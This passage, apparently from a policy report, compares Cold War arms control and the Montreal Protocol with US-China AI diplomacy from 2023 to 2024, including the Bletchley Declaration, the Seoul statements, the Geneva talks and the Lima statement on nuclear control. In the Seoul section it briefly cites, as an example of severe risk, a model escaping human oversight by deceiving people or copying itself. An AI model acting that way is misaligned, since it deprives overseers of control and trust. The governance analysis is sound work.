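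The superpowers spent the next nine years arguing about inspections. Kimball and Boese write in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* that American generals and weapons scientists feared the Soviet Union would cheat. According to Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, the military even suggested that the Soviet Union might test bombs behind the moon. Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as spies. In 1958 an international conference of experts concluded that monitoring stations, with inspections when necessary, could verify a complete test ban. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain then stopped testing for nearly three years, but their negotiators could not agree on inspections.

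In September 1961 Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered to ban only tests in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect without on-site inspections. The Soviet Union, which had just resumed testing, refused. In July 1963 Nikita Khrushchev accepted a ban covering the atmosphere, outer space and the sea because it avoided inspections, and the negotiators finished in ten days. He ruled out even one inspection on Soviet soil and did not trust American assurances that inspectors would not spy.

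Soviet ideology did not change between Moscow's refusal of a test ban and its acceptance of one in 1963, so ideology cannot explain the reversal. The missile crisis and the public outcry over fallout are more likely explanations. Khrushchev may also have had less to lose by 1963, since the nuclear powers had carried out a record 178 tests in 1962.

Each party to the treaty relied on the monitoring systems it already had, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. No joint inspectorate enforced the treaty. If a government tested in the open, its rival would find out, and both superpowers kept to the ban.

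But the treaty did fairly little to control arms. Kennedy won the support of his military chiefs by promising an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. The National Security Archive calls the treaty a significant success for public health, but points out that it made underground testing routine and so helped both countries develop new weapons. France and China, which had not joined, continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980. Once the fallout decreased, so did public pressure for a complete ban. Negotiators did not conclude one until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

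### Ships and smallpox

American and Soviet warships followed each other at close range for much of the 1960s. In May 1967 the American destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet ships in the Sea of Japan two days in a row. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed into the sea after flying low past the aircraft carrier USS *Essex*. Either accident could have led the two nuclear powers to fire on each other.

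Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972, American and Soviet captains had to keep clear of the other navy's formations and stop aiming guns or missile launchers at its ships in mock attacks. Both navies also had to warn of exercises that endangered shipping. They gave up some harassment but continued to shadow each other and prepare for war. Breaches were easy to detect because the crew of the threatened ship saw them. Officers from the two navies met each year to review complaints, with little political interference.

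The agreement was largely self-enforcing, because a captain who drove at another ship endangered his own crew and invited the same treatment later. Dangerous encounters became rarer but did not end. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in a dispute over the right to sail through Soviet territorial waters.

Smallpox was less of an emergency for either superpower. Both had eliminated it at home, but travellers could bring it back, so both had to keep vaccinating. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed to the World Health Organization's annual assembly in Minneapolis that all countries eradicate the disease together. He quoted a letter in which Thomas Jefferson had told Edward Jenner, the inventor of the vaccine, that future nations would know of smallpox only from history.

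Countries contributed vaccine, money and staff to the smallpox campaign. The Soviet Union eventually donated more than a billion doses. The United States, which had been more interested in malaria, became a major supporter in the 1960s, and an American doctor, Donald Henderson, led the intensified campaign from 1967. Success was unusually easy to check because smallpox causes a visible rash and leaves scars. Health workers searched from house to house and paid rewards for reports of cases, and international commissions examined countries before declaring them free of the disease. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

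Neither government had to concede anything to the other's worldview. Each could also present the campaign as proof of its own system's generosity, so the rivalry may even have helped.

### The weapons nobody could inspect

While Soviet doctors were helping to eradicate smallpox, the Soviet military was preparing to use the virus as a weapon. This work was part of a large secret programme that broke the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention.

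No accident or attack prompted the Biological Weapons Convention. Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, when his advisers saw little military use for them alongside nuclear arms. Britain had already proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, and the Soviet Union accepted this in 1971. The parties promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents without a peaceful justification. This mostly confirmed a decision the United States had already made, but compliance would have required the Soviet Union to close a programme it wanted to keep.

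The Biological Weapons Convention does not provide for inspections. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. After signing, Moscow expanded its biological weapons programme through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and the Russian government did not admit to the programme until 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

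An engineered epidemic could have harmed both superpowers, so in principle they shared the danger, but the Soviet government thought it could gain from biological weapons in secret. A germ weapons plant can look much like a vaccine factory, and the work releases no fallout unless there is an accident. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed that the Americans were also running a secret programme. If his colleagues believed this too, better inspection might have removed one of their reasons for cheating as well as the opportunity.

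The Soviet political system made cheating hard to detect, because a government that controls the press can hide a large programme more easily than an open society can. But Soviet leaders did not need an unusual idea of what biology was for to want a weapon they thought their enemy had.

### Why some agreements held

The agreements that held left both governments free to pursue their larger aims. The hotline did not restrict any missiles, and the two navies still expected to fight each other if war came. The agreements also dealt with dangers that both sides had experienced, such as fallout, collisions at sea and the days of waiting during the Cuban missile crisis. Finally, a breach either could be detected from abroad, as with a nuclear test in the atmosphere, or endangered the side that committed it, as with reckless sailing.

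The Baruch Plan failed because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted atomic weapons and would have had to give them up. Biological weapons had caused neither superpower a comparable shock, and compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention was also impossible to check from outside, so it is unclear which weakness mattered more. These agreements can only suggest a pattern, because there are few of them and they are famous partly for how they turned out.

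They also leave open whether rivals with opposed aims can accept deep limits. The arms control treaties of May 1972 are some evidence that they can. The superpowers capped their missile launchers and missile defences while Leonid Brezhnev was still committed to the worldwide advance of socialism. Each side could count the other's launch sites by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 went further, eliminating a whole class of missiles under on-site inspection. But Mikhail Gorbachev was by then changing Soviet aims, so the treaty is a poor test of whether opposed aims prevent deep limits.

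Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, draw on this record to argue that the United States and China can compete over AI and still cooperate against disasters. They think Donald Trump's preference for deals based on shared interests might help, because Washington would no longer be asking for shared values. But they also think it matters what each side says it wants from AI. If China's leaders believed that America wanted AI for military supremacy and to stir up dissent inside China, they might see a threat to the Communist Party's survival. They could then take less care over safety or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan. Brundage and Werner therefore want Washington to reassure Beijing. Soviet leaders signed the hotline agreement without much reassurance about American intentions, so reassurance may not be necessary for an agreement that requires so little of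 either side. It would probably help with more ambitious agreements.

### Sharing safety technology with a rival

Governments could go further than an incident channel by helping a rival make its technology safer, as the United States has sometimes done. The best-known example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorization. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) says that Washington shared the technology with Moscow to lower the risk of an accidental or rogue launch.

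Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, studied where American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union and later Russia succeeded and failed, and compared this with the record on China. According to Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Ding found that cooperation on more complex safety systems depends on a high degree of trust. A government can explain the idea of a coded lock without showing anyone a warhead, but a more complex system requires specialists from both countries to work together closely, and each side risks exposing something sensitive.

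That trust does not seem to follow from similar politics. The Soviet Union and China were both communist states, but American experts had a history of working contacts with the Soviets. According to RAND, the lack of earlier engagement hindered cooperation with China and Pakistan, even though circumstances tended to favour sharing.

"Lack" is perhaps too strong a word for China. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that cooperation on nuclear science, power and civil safety began soon after the political opening of the early 1970s, and that China was eager to learn. Contacts on civil reactors may not create enough trust for work on weapons.

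Contacts can also lapse. The United States and China jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but strategic competition has since "derailed official engagement", according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Experts from both countries still met there unofficially in July 2026.

Some safety technology can also make a rival more dangerous. American officials worried that better locks would encourage Pakistan to keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness, which might have increased the overall risk. RAND sees a similar problem in AI. A test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could be used to train a model to carry them out. Training on human ratings can make a system follow Communist Party doctrine as easily as liberal values. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient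 designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese companies short of chips.

RAND therefore considers it safer to begin with less technical subjects, such as risk management and incident reporting. The United States might learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations in force in January 2025 required some form of it.

### How far the comparison reaches

Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, many of which stress the differences between the two. Governments built the bomb, whereas private companies build most frontier AI. A president can order a state laboratory to stop testing, but needs laws or contracts to stop a company from training a model. Even in 1963, Kennedy had to offer his own weapons laboratories something in return for their support.

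Software is also far harder to contain than uranium. Anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can copy them at almost no cost. In the works Hatz reviews, the nearest equivalent to nuclear material is chips, because they are physical objects and few companies make them. But chips give off no radiation, and controlling them does little once somebody has released a trained model. Training is also hard to detect. American instruments could pick up a Soviet test in the atmosphere, but a large training run looks much like any other use of a data centre. Mauricio Baker, in one of the more hopeful works, argues that inspectors could reduce the problem to the level they managed with nuclear arms if they concentrated on chips and developed the methods in advance.

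The third difference, which several of the works note, is that people disagree today about the risk from AI, whereas after Hiroshima the whole world could see what the new weapon did. The difference is real, but agreement about the danger was not enough to produce an agreement about control, since the Baruch Plan was effectively dead within eighteen months of Hiroshima. Hatz reports a related argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from stopping the spread of weapons.

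Hatz concludes that the nuclear comparison is still useful for naming strategic problems, warning against repeating past mistakes and making bold proposals thinkable. Her sample probably favours that conclusion, because she included only works written to draw lessons from the nuclear case.

These objections are strongest against proposals to copy the Baruch Plan or nuclear inspections. They are much weaker against copying the hotline, which needed none of the missing conditions. The hotline agreement limited nothing, so the two governments did not have to control private developers or stop anything from spreading. They also did not have to agree on what the danger was. The United States argued in a working paper of December 1962 that listing in advance every situation in which leaders might use the link was neither necessary nor desirable. Two governments could set up an incident channel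 for AI, as the United States and China agreed to do in 2026, even if they disagreed about whether superintelligence is possible.

Private developers matter more once the hotline exists. In 1967 the White House could tell Moscow what the American fleet was doing because the fleet reported to it. A government whose companies run the AI systems may learn of an accident late, or from the country that suffered it. It would need prompt reports from those companies to send reliable information.

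## The ozone treaty: different development goals, one hazard

The Cold War agreements that lasted left both superpowers free to pursue their larger aims. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required more of governments. They promised to give up chemicals that whole industries depended on, even though each government wanted different things from those chemicals.

The most important of these were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), stable gases that are neither flammable nor poisonous. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland suggested that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys ozone in a chain reaction. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer and cataracts.

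### What each side wanted

The United States accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use in the mid-1970s. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and that in 1978 the government banned most sprays that used CFCs. American producers then had less to lose from an international treaty. By 1986 they were also making progress on substitutes that they could sell abroad.

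European governments mainly wanted to protect their chemical companies. Richard Benedick (2005), who was the chief US negotiator, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that he came across an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French chemical company.

China and India used few CFCs but expected to need many more, especially for refrigeration. By 1989 China had twelve factories making them and India had four (Pfluger, 2010, *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*). A spokesman for China's environmental agency accepted that the Chinese, as a fifth of humanity, would suffer most if the ozone layer broke down, but said "the call for modernization is so irresistible" that China would keep producing the chemicals. An Indian diplomat told Benedick that ozone was a "rich man's problem" and needed a "rich man's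 solution".

Ozone loss also endangered some countries more than others. Sunstein points out that the resulting skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin, so many developing countries had less to gain from a treaty.

### Cuts, delay and a trade ban

In Montreal, the United States proposed cutting CFCs by 95% and the Europeans proposed a freeze. They settled on a 50% cut by 1998. In London in June 1990, governments replaced this target with a complete phase-out. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that industrialized countries would cut CFCs by 20% in 1993, 50% by 1995 and 85% by 1997, and would stop using them in 2000.

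Developing countries that used less than 300 grams of the controlled chemicals per person a year could wait ten years before starting cuts, and could increase their use in the meantime to meet "basic domestic needs". This made joining easier, but Pfluger cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil would double the 1986 level of CFC production even if all four kept to the rules.

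The parties also banned trade with non-parties in CFCs and in products containing them. The economist Scott Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, explains why other countries believed the parties would enforce the ban. Without it, factories could have avoided the production cuts by moving to non-party countries and exporting from there, which economists call leakage. The parties therefore had their own reason to close their markets. A country that stayed out would lose customers for its refrigerators, and would lose more as other countries joined. Barrett reports that the parties never had to apply the ban, because the threat of it was enough.

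### The Multilateral Fund

China and India still refused to join. They argued that rich countries had caused the damage and should pay the extra cost of repairing it. In 1989 China proposed an international fund for this purpose, and governments meeting in London the following year agreed to create one.

UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) shows how openly governments bargained. Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN's environment programme, said that newly industrializing nations needed incentives to "leapfrog the CFC phase". Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. An earlier UNEP paper had estimated capital costs at about $120 million for the existing parties and another $100–120 million if China, India, Brazil and others joined. One major contributor asked governments not to treat the fund as a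 precedent for other negotiations.

The Multilateral Fund had an initial budget of $160 million for 1991 to 1993. The parties raised this to $200 million in June 1991 and welcomed China's announcement that it would join, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British parliament. India joined in 1992. Pfluger writes that both countries signed in June 1990, but UNEP listed them as non-parties at that month's meeting, where they said only that they intended to sign.

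The two governments had different reasons for accepting. China's leaders wanted to keep exporting and expected the fund to cover most of the cost of switching. India was more reluctant. About two-thirds of its users were small or informal businesses that officials could hardly identify, and critics warned of "green imperialism". The government feared depending on substitutes that only foreign companies could make, so it pushed rich countries to transfer the technology, and they promised to do so in the London amendment. Pfluger concludes that money, technology and the threat of trade sanctions outweighed India's objections without removing them.

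Richard Smith (2010), who led the American team in the 1990 negotiations, agrees that the fund and the longer timetable were essential to overcoming Chinese and Indian reluctance.

By 2007, according to Sunstein, global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95%, and their concentrations in the atmosphere had been declining since 1994. The fund worked slowly at first. Down To Earth's *The road ahead* reports that its projects were supposed to eliminate about 84,000 tonnes of these chemicals, weighted by the damage each one does, but had eliminated only 20,487 by the end of 1996.

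### Why it worked

Sunstein emphasizes that the United States would have gained even by acting alone. The table shows the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimates from the time. Amounts are in billions of 1985 dollars, and the last two columns give the expected ozone loss.

| | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Loss by 2050 | Loss by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | – | – | 15.7% | 50% |
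| US acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 10.4% | 49% |
| International agreement | 3,575 | 21 | 1.9% | 1.2% |

On these figures the United States did best by cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, like the state with the small prize in the worked game, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. But acting alone would only have postponed the damage, because other countries' emissions would have destroyed almost as much ozone by 2100. The United States therefore had good reason to pay others to join, and its share of a $160 million fund was tiny compared with the extra benefit.

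The benefits come mostly from avoiding skin cancer deaths, some as late as 2165, so they depend heavily on how economists value lives saved far in the future. Daniel Magraw, responding to a 2008 version of Sunstein's article, doubts that cost-benefit analysis is reliable for such questions. Sunstein's argument, however, requires only that officials believed the treaty was a bargain. The fact that a study by the president's economic advisers helped settle a dispute inside the Reagan administration supports this.

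Benedick gives more credit to scientists and the market. When he was negotiating, researchers had not yet shown that CFCs were thinning the ozone layer worldwide, and many considered the "hole" over Antarctica an anomaly. He also says that the best available technology could not at first meet the targets. Substitutes were expected but not ready, and companies invested in them because the treaty guaranteed that the market for CFCs would shrink. AT&T, for example, helped develop a citrus-based cleaner for circuit boards.

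By 1990 the Europeans had changed their minds and favoured a complete phase-out, partly because Imperial Chemical Industries, the British producer that had resisted controls, had seen that it could profit from the substitutes. Better evidence of the danger and new commercial opportunities were enough to bring in the rich producing countries, but China and India also wanted payment and more time.

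### Why Kyoto went differently

Governments' development goals also differed when they negotiated the Kyoto Protocol on climate change in 1997. Poor countries again wanted to grow and blamed rich countries for most of the damage. The negotiators did not resolve this difference. Industrialized countries promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions by about 5% on average between 2008 and 2012, while China and India joined without having to make any cuts. The United States refused to ratify, partly because officials feared industry would move to countries without limits.

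Kyoto had no equivalent of the trade ban. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could demand a generous limit for that period before agreeing to one. In 2005 Canada's emissions were about 30% above its target.

Kyoto's payments to poor countries also worked badly. Its Clean Development Mechanism let companies in developing countries earn credits by reducing emissions and sell them to rich countries. Barrett cites research showing that some refrigerant makers could earn almost twice as much by destroying a waste gas as by selling the refrigerant. This gave them a reason to make more refrigerant so that they would have more waste gas to destroy. The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund instead paid the extra cost of changing to a safer product.

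The most important condition missing from the climate negotiations was probably a cheap substitute. CFCs could be replaced with other chemicals, and people hardly noticed which coolant was in their refrigerator. Dealing with climate change, as Smith notes, affects almost every part of the economy. Prominent estimates suggested that Kyoto would cost the United States more than the country would gain, so the country best able to pay or threaten others had little wish to do either. Barrett puts more weight on weak enforcement but concedes that the starting conditions for the ozone treaty were "unusually favourable".

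The later history of the ozone treaty supports this explanation. In 2007 its parties, including China and India, agreed to phase out another group of refrigerants faster, which also warm the climate. Barrett cites an estimate that this would help the climate about as much as Kyoto was designed to. The same governments, with much the same development goals, could agree on a few industrial gases but not on fossil fuels.

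### What AI negotiators could offer

Aid like the Multilateral Fund's might bring countries with different visions of AI into a safety agreement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests giving states behind the frontier AI resources and technology as a reason to join. Under its proposal, states with a safety certificate would also restrict trade in AI products with those without one, much as the ozone treaty's parties threatened to do with CFCs. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) likewise proposes helping developing countries with infrastructure and skills, which China already promises to do.

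The ozone fund gave countries a substitute for the dangerous product, so each refrigerator factory that switched made everyone safer, including the people who paid for the switch. But chips that run a crop-disease programme can also help train a frontier model, and a model that assists a medical laboratory may be able to help someone design a pathogen. A fund that handed out such chips and models could spread the danger it was meant to reduce.

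Some gifts would be safer than others. Donors could provide computing power or models through their own data centres, where they could watch for misuse and cut off access. But recipients would then depend on the donors, as India feared it would for CFC substitutes, and governments that want sovereign AI would probably object. Giving away a model's weights would avoid this dependence, but donors could not take them back. Training engineers would carry less risk, but it may not be much of an inducement if the engineers have no computing power to use.

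AI systems limited to one task are the closest equivalent to a safe substitute. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal to put advanced AI development under an international body, cites the Montreal Protocol as a precedent and would not restrict systems for medical imaging or fraud detection. A government that wants AI for its hospitals might accept a limit on frontier models in exchange for help with such systems. China's planners want more, since AI Plus calls for agents that can do many kinds of work. Substitutes can also cause a different harm. *MAGIC* praises the switch from CFCs to hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Multilateral Fund now helps countries move away from them.

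Payment is also less likely to work between the United States and China than between either of them and a poorer country. Pfluger, drawing on Barrett's earlier work, says side payments can promote cooperation only when the countries' positions are different enough. The United States cared much more about protecting ozone than China or India did, and could afford to pay them. Both the United States and China want powerful AI, and neither has an obvious way to compensate the other for giving it up. If they were willing to limit themselves, they could use payments to bring in countries such as India, which wants better access to advanced models.

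A ten-year delay could also be riskier with AI. Ozone damage depends on total emissions, so a small country that kept using CFCs for a while did limited harm, whereas a single AI system might cause a disaster. Governments could safely give a long exemption to a country with no prospect of building such a system in that time, but they would have to judge this in advance, and the cost of building one may be falling. Paying countries to stay out of frontier development might also repeat Kyoto's mistake with refrigerants, by giving some of them a reason to start a programme so they could be paid to stop it.

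## From Bletchley Park to Lima: agreement on risk, 2023 to 2024

China and India joined the ozone treaty only after rich countries had promised them money. In November 2023 both agreed to a text on the dangers of frontier AI that came with no fund. Over the following year the United States and China tried twice more to agree on AI risk, in official talks in Geneva and at a presidential meeting in Lima.

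### The Bletchley Declaration

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to a joint declaration. They included the United States, China, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, so governments with all three visions of what AI is for accepted the same text.

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Such harm might occur because people misuse a model or because a model does not do what its makers intended. The attending governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they admitted that nobody fully understands what these models can do.

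The declaration required little of the governments that signed it. They resolved to cooperate and to act on the dangers "as appropriate", with each writing its own policies to suit its circumstances and laws. They encouraged but did not require companies to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. Their most specific plans were to support a network of safety researchers and to meet again in 2024.

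The text also appealed to governments with different visions of AI, and none had to give up any part of its vision to agree. It begins with the opportunities AI offers, recommends a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, and welcomes help for developing countries that want to build up their own AI.

A smaller group went further on the second day, when leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Under the plan in *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), governments would see that outside experts tested frontier models for dangerous capabilities before and after release. They would share the results, when they safely could, with other countries where companies released the models. China, India and the Emirates were not in this group. The list of participants doesn't show whether China declined or the hosts never invited it.

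### What China did not sign in Seoul

South Korea and Britain held the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, leaders of the same ten countries and the EU issued the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (South Korea's presidential office, 2024). On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a longer statement on severe risks. Chinese officials took part in the ministers' discussions in Seoul, but China joined neither statement.

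The ministers promised to work out shared thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without added safeguards. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives two examples of such risks. A model might help a terrorist group make chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. The ministers didn't set any thresholds in Seoul, but they aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

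| Text | US | China | India | UAE | What governments agreed to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Cooperate on understanding the risks |
| Bletchley testing plan | Yes | No | No | No | Test models and share some results |
| Seoul ministers' statement | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Work out thresholds for severe risk |

India and the United Arab Emirates want AI for development and for control over their own technology, and both signed the ministers' statement. Governments with those aims could accept the idea of thresholds, so China's interest in development is a poor explanation for its absence. China may have objected to the forum, since its officials had said in Geneva a week earlier that the United Nations should lead on AI governance. It may also have been unwilling to let a group made up largely of American allies help decide which Chinese models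 were dangerous. Neither explanation has official confirmation.

At Seoul, sixteen AI companies, including some based in the United States and China, promised to publish frameworks showing how they would measure the risks of their frontier models. At least one Chinese company thus made a more specific promise than the Chinese government did, and it probably would not have done so if Beijing had strongly opposed the idea.

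### The talks in Geneva

When Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, they agreed to bring their experts together. American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 for the first official talks between the two countries on AI.

Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology and national security at the White House, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side. The Commerce Department, which administers export controls, also sent officials. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

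Before the talks, American officials told reporters not to expect a joint statement and said that the two sides would discuss how each defines "risk" and "safety" (Han, *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'*, 2024). They also ruled out any technical collaboration and said that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation" (Nextgov, *US, China to meet on AI risks*, 2024). This excluded one of the main subjects that Beijing wanted to raise.

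Each government published its own summary afterwards. The American one, *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (White House, 2024), emphasizes that AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy for people to benefit from it. It also records American concern about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China).

The Chinese foreign ministry wrote about using AI for economic and social development and about a leading role for the United Nations. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2024), China also took a "stern stance" on American "restrictions and pressure".

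The summaries have more in common than these complaints suggest. The White House also supported AI for sustainable development in rich and poor countries, and the foreign ministry also said that AI poses risks. Each government could easily repeat the other's general aims. They clashed over each other's actions, with the United States objecting to some of China's uses of AI and China objecting to US limits on its access to chips.

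Watson did not say which misuse she meant. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) points to China's digital surveillance system, which uses AI to help track citizens. If she meant surveillance, her complaint would reflect a disagreement about what AI is for. But an American official quoted in Reuters' *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* had complained that China's rapid use of AI, in military and other sectors, often undermined the security of the United States and its allies. That complaint is about a rival's strength, and the United States could have made it even if both countries wanted AI for the same purposes.

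### Why no second round followed

Neither summary gave a date for another meeting, and the two governments held no second round before Biden left office in January 2025.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the choice of delegates. They say the United States sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation shifted from risk to politics and trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) instead describes the American team as generalists from diplomacy and the National Security Council. It concludes that neither government had an institution with both technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them, and that this is why the channel did not survive the change of American administration.

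The two accounts cannot both be right about the Americans. The official summaries name the agencies but only a few of the people, so outsiders cannot tell how much expertise the participants had. The change of administration also cannot explain what happened in the eight months before it, when President Biden said he wanted to keep talking.

Export controls may have contributed. A week after the talks, RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, predicted that the controls would overshadow any further round. It cited a Reuters report that Washington might extend them from chips to AI software. The American election in November also gave Beijing a reason to wait, since a new president might drop any agreement. The evidence doesn't show which of these mattered most. But if MacCarthy and Schonander are right that the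 conversation drifted into trade, disputes over chips were a more likely obstacle than disagreement about the ultimate purpose of AI.

### The Lima statement

On 16 November 2024, two months before leaving office, Biden met Xi in Lima. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) says the two presidents "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that militaries should develop AI prudently and responsibly. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results of the Geneva track as modest and the nuclear statement as its most significant advance.

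The United States had made the same commitment on its own in 2022 and had spent months pressing China to match it. At a briefing in Lima, a reporter said that China had recently refused to endorse a similar promise at a conference in Seoul. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, would not say why Beijing had changed its position, only that there was no agreement at Woodside and there was one now (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, White House, 2024).

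The presidents did not sign a document, set up inspections or arrange further talks. They also did not define human control, so it is unclear whether a general who approves a strike within two minutes because a computer recommends it would count as being in control. Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons over to AI, and that the incoming Trump administration had given no assurance that it would carry the agreement forward. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* points out that the Chinese government put the sentence on human control at the very end of the main part of its own summary.

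Paul Scharre, an expert on military AI at an American think tank, had called human control of nuclear weapons "a low bar to clear" in an interview for Keaten's *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva* (2024). MacCarthy and Schonander go further and say that the statement was not a formal agreement. They argue that each government already thought the restraint was wise and would have kept to it whatever the other did, so the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce it. If they are right, the statement did almost nothing to change either government's behavior.

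But then it is odd that China resisted for so long. Chinese officials may have disliked saying anything in public about how they would use nuclear weapons. RSIS cites a January 2024 estimate that China had about 500 warheads and the United States 3,708, and the weaker side may prefer to keep its rival uncertain. Or Beijing may have withheld its agreement hoping to get something in return. Neither motive has much to do with what China wants from AI.

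### Shared fears or empty promises

On a hopeful reading of this record, governments with different visions of AI saw the same dangers and said so together. RSIS takes American and Chinese support for such texts as a sign of common ground. By the Lima meeting, the two countries had also co-sponsored each other's resolutions on AI at the UN General Assembly.

On the sceptical reading, countries agreed to the texts because the texts required nothing of them. China agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which left every decision to national governments. It was not party to the plan to test models and share results, or to the statement on thresholds. The Geneva talks between China and the United States, where officials had to discuss each other's conduct, led to no second meeting. A commentary in Project Syndicate concluded from the talks that both countries would continue to pay "lip service to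 dialogue despite their obvious rivalry".

The promises were shallow, as the sceptics say, but this does not show that different visions would have blocked deeper ones. The best evidence comes from Seoul, where the visions did not divide governments in the expected way, since India and the Emirates signed and China did not. Even this evidence is weak, because the ministers promised only to prepare proposals. Lima offers hardly any evidence, because no government says that AI is for launching nuclear weapons, so the two presidents had no conflict of purpose to overcome.

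The hopeful reading is correct in a narrower sense, because different visions did not stop the two governments from describing the danger in the same terms. China's leaders may not have believed every word, but they accepted a text that names both misuse and loss of control. They would have had little reason to endorse such a warning if the pursuit of productivity had made them unable to see any catastrophic danger in AI.

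### Export controls as a rival explanation

The United States restricted China's access to AI technology throughout this period. According to Nextgov, it had revised its export rules several times in the 18 months before Geneva because it was concerned that China would use Nvidia's chips for military purposes. In August 2023, Biden also restricted American investment in Chinese AI. WBHM's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that Xi used his opening remarks in Lima to criticize the policy of "small yard, high fences", the American phrase for guarding a few technologies very strictly. Biden defended the controls, and Sullivan said his team would urge its successors to keep them.

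The controls were in force both when the two governments agreed and when they did not, so they cannot by themselves explain the difference. They may explain how far the governments could go. The presidents could promise human control of nuclear weapons without mentioning chips. Joint testing of frontier models would have been much harder to agree on, because it could have helped China improve its models while American officials were trying to hold them back. This is a worry about relative gains rather than about what either side wants from AI.

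The chip controls are partly connected to the visions, though. The Diplomat's *Striking a Balance* (2024) observes that American fears about Chinese misuse of AI are part of the justification for them. If Washington withholds chips because it expects China to use them for surveillance, a disagreement about what AI is for is indirectly affecting the talks. But Sullivan gave a military reason in Lima, saying that the United States restricts the most advanced chips so that nobody can use them against it or its allies.

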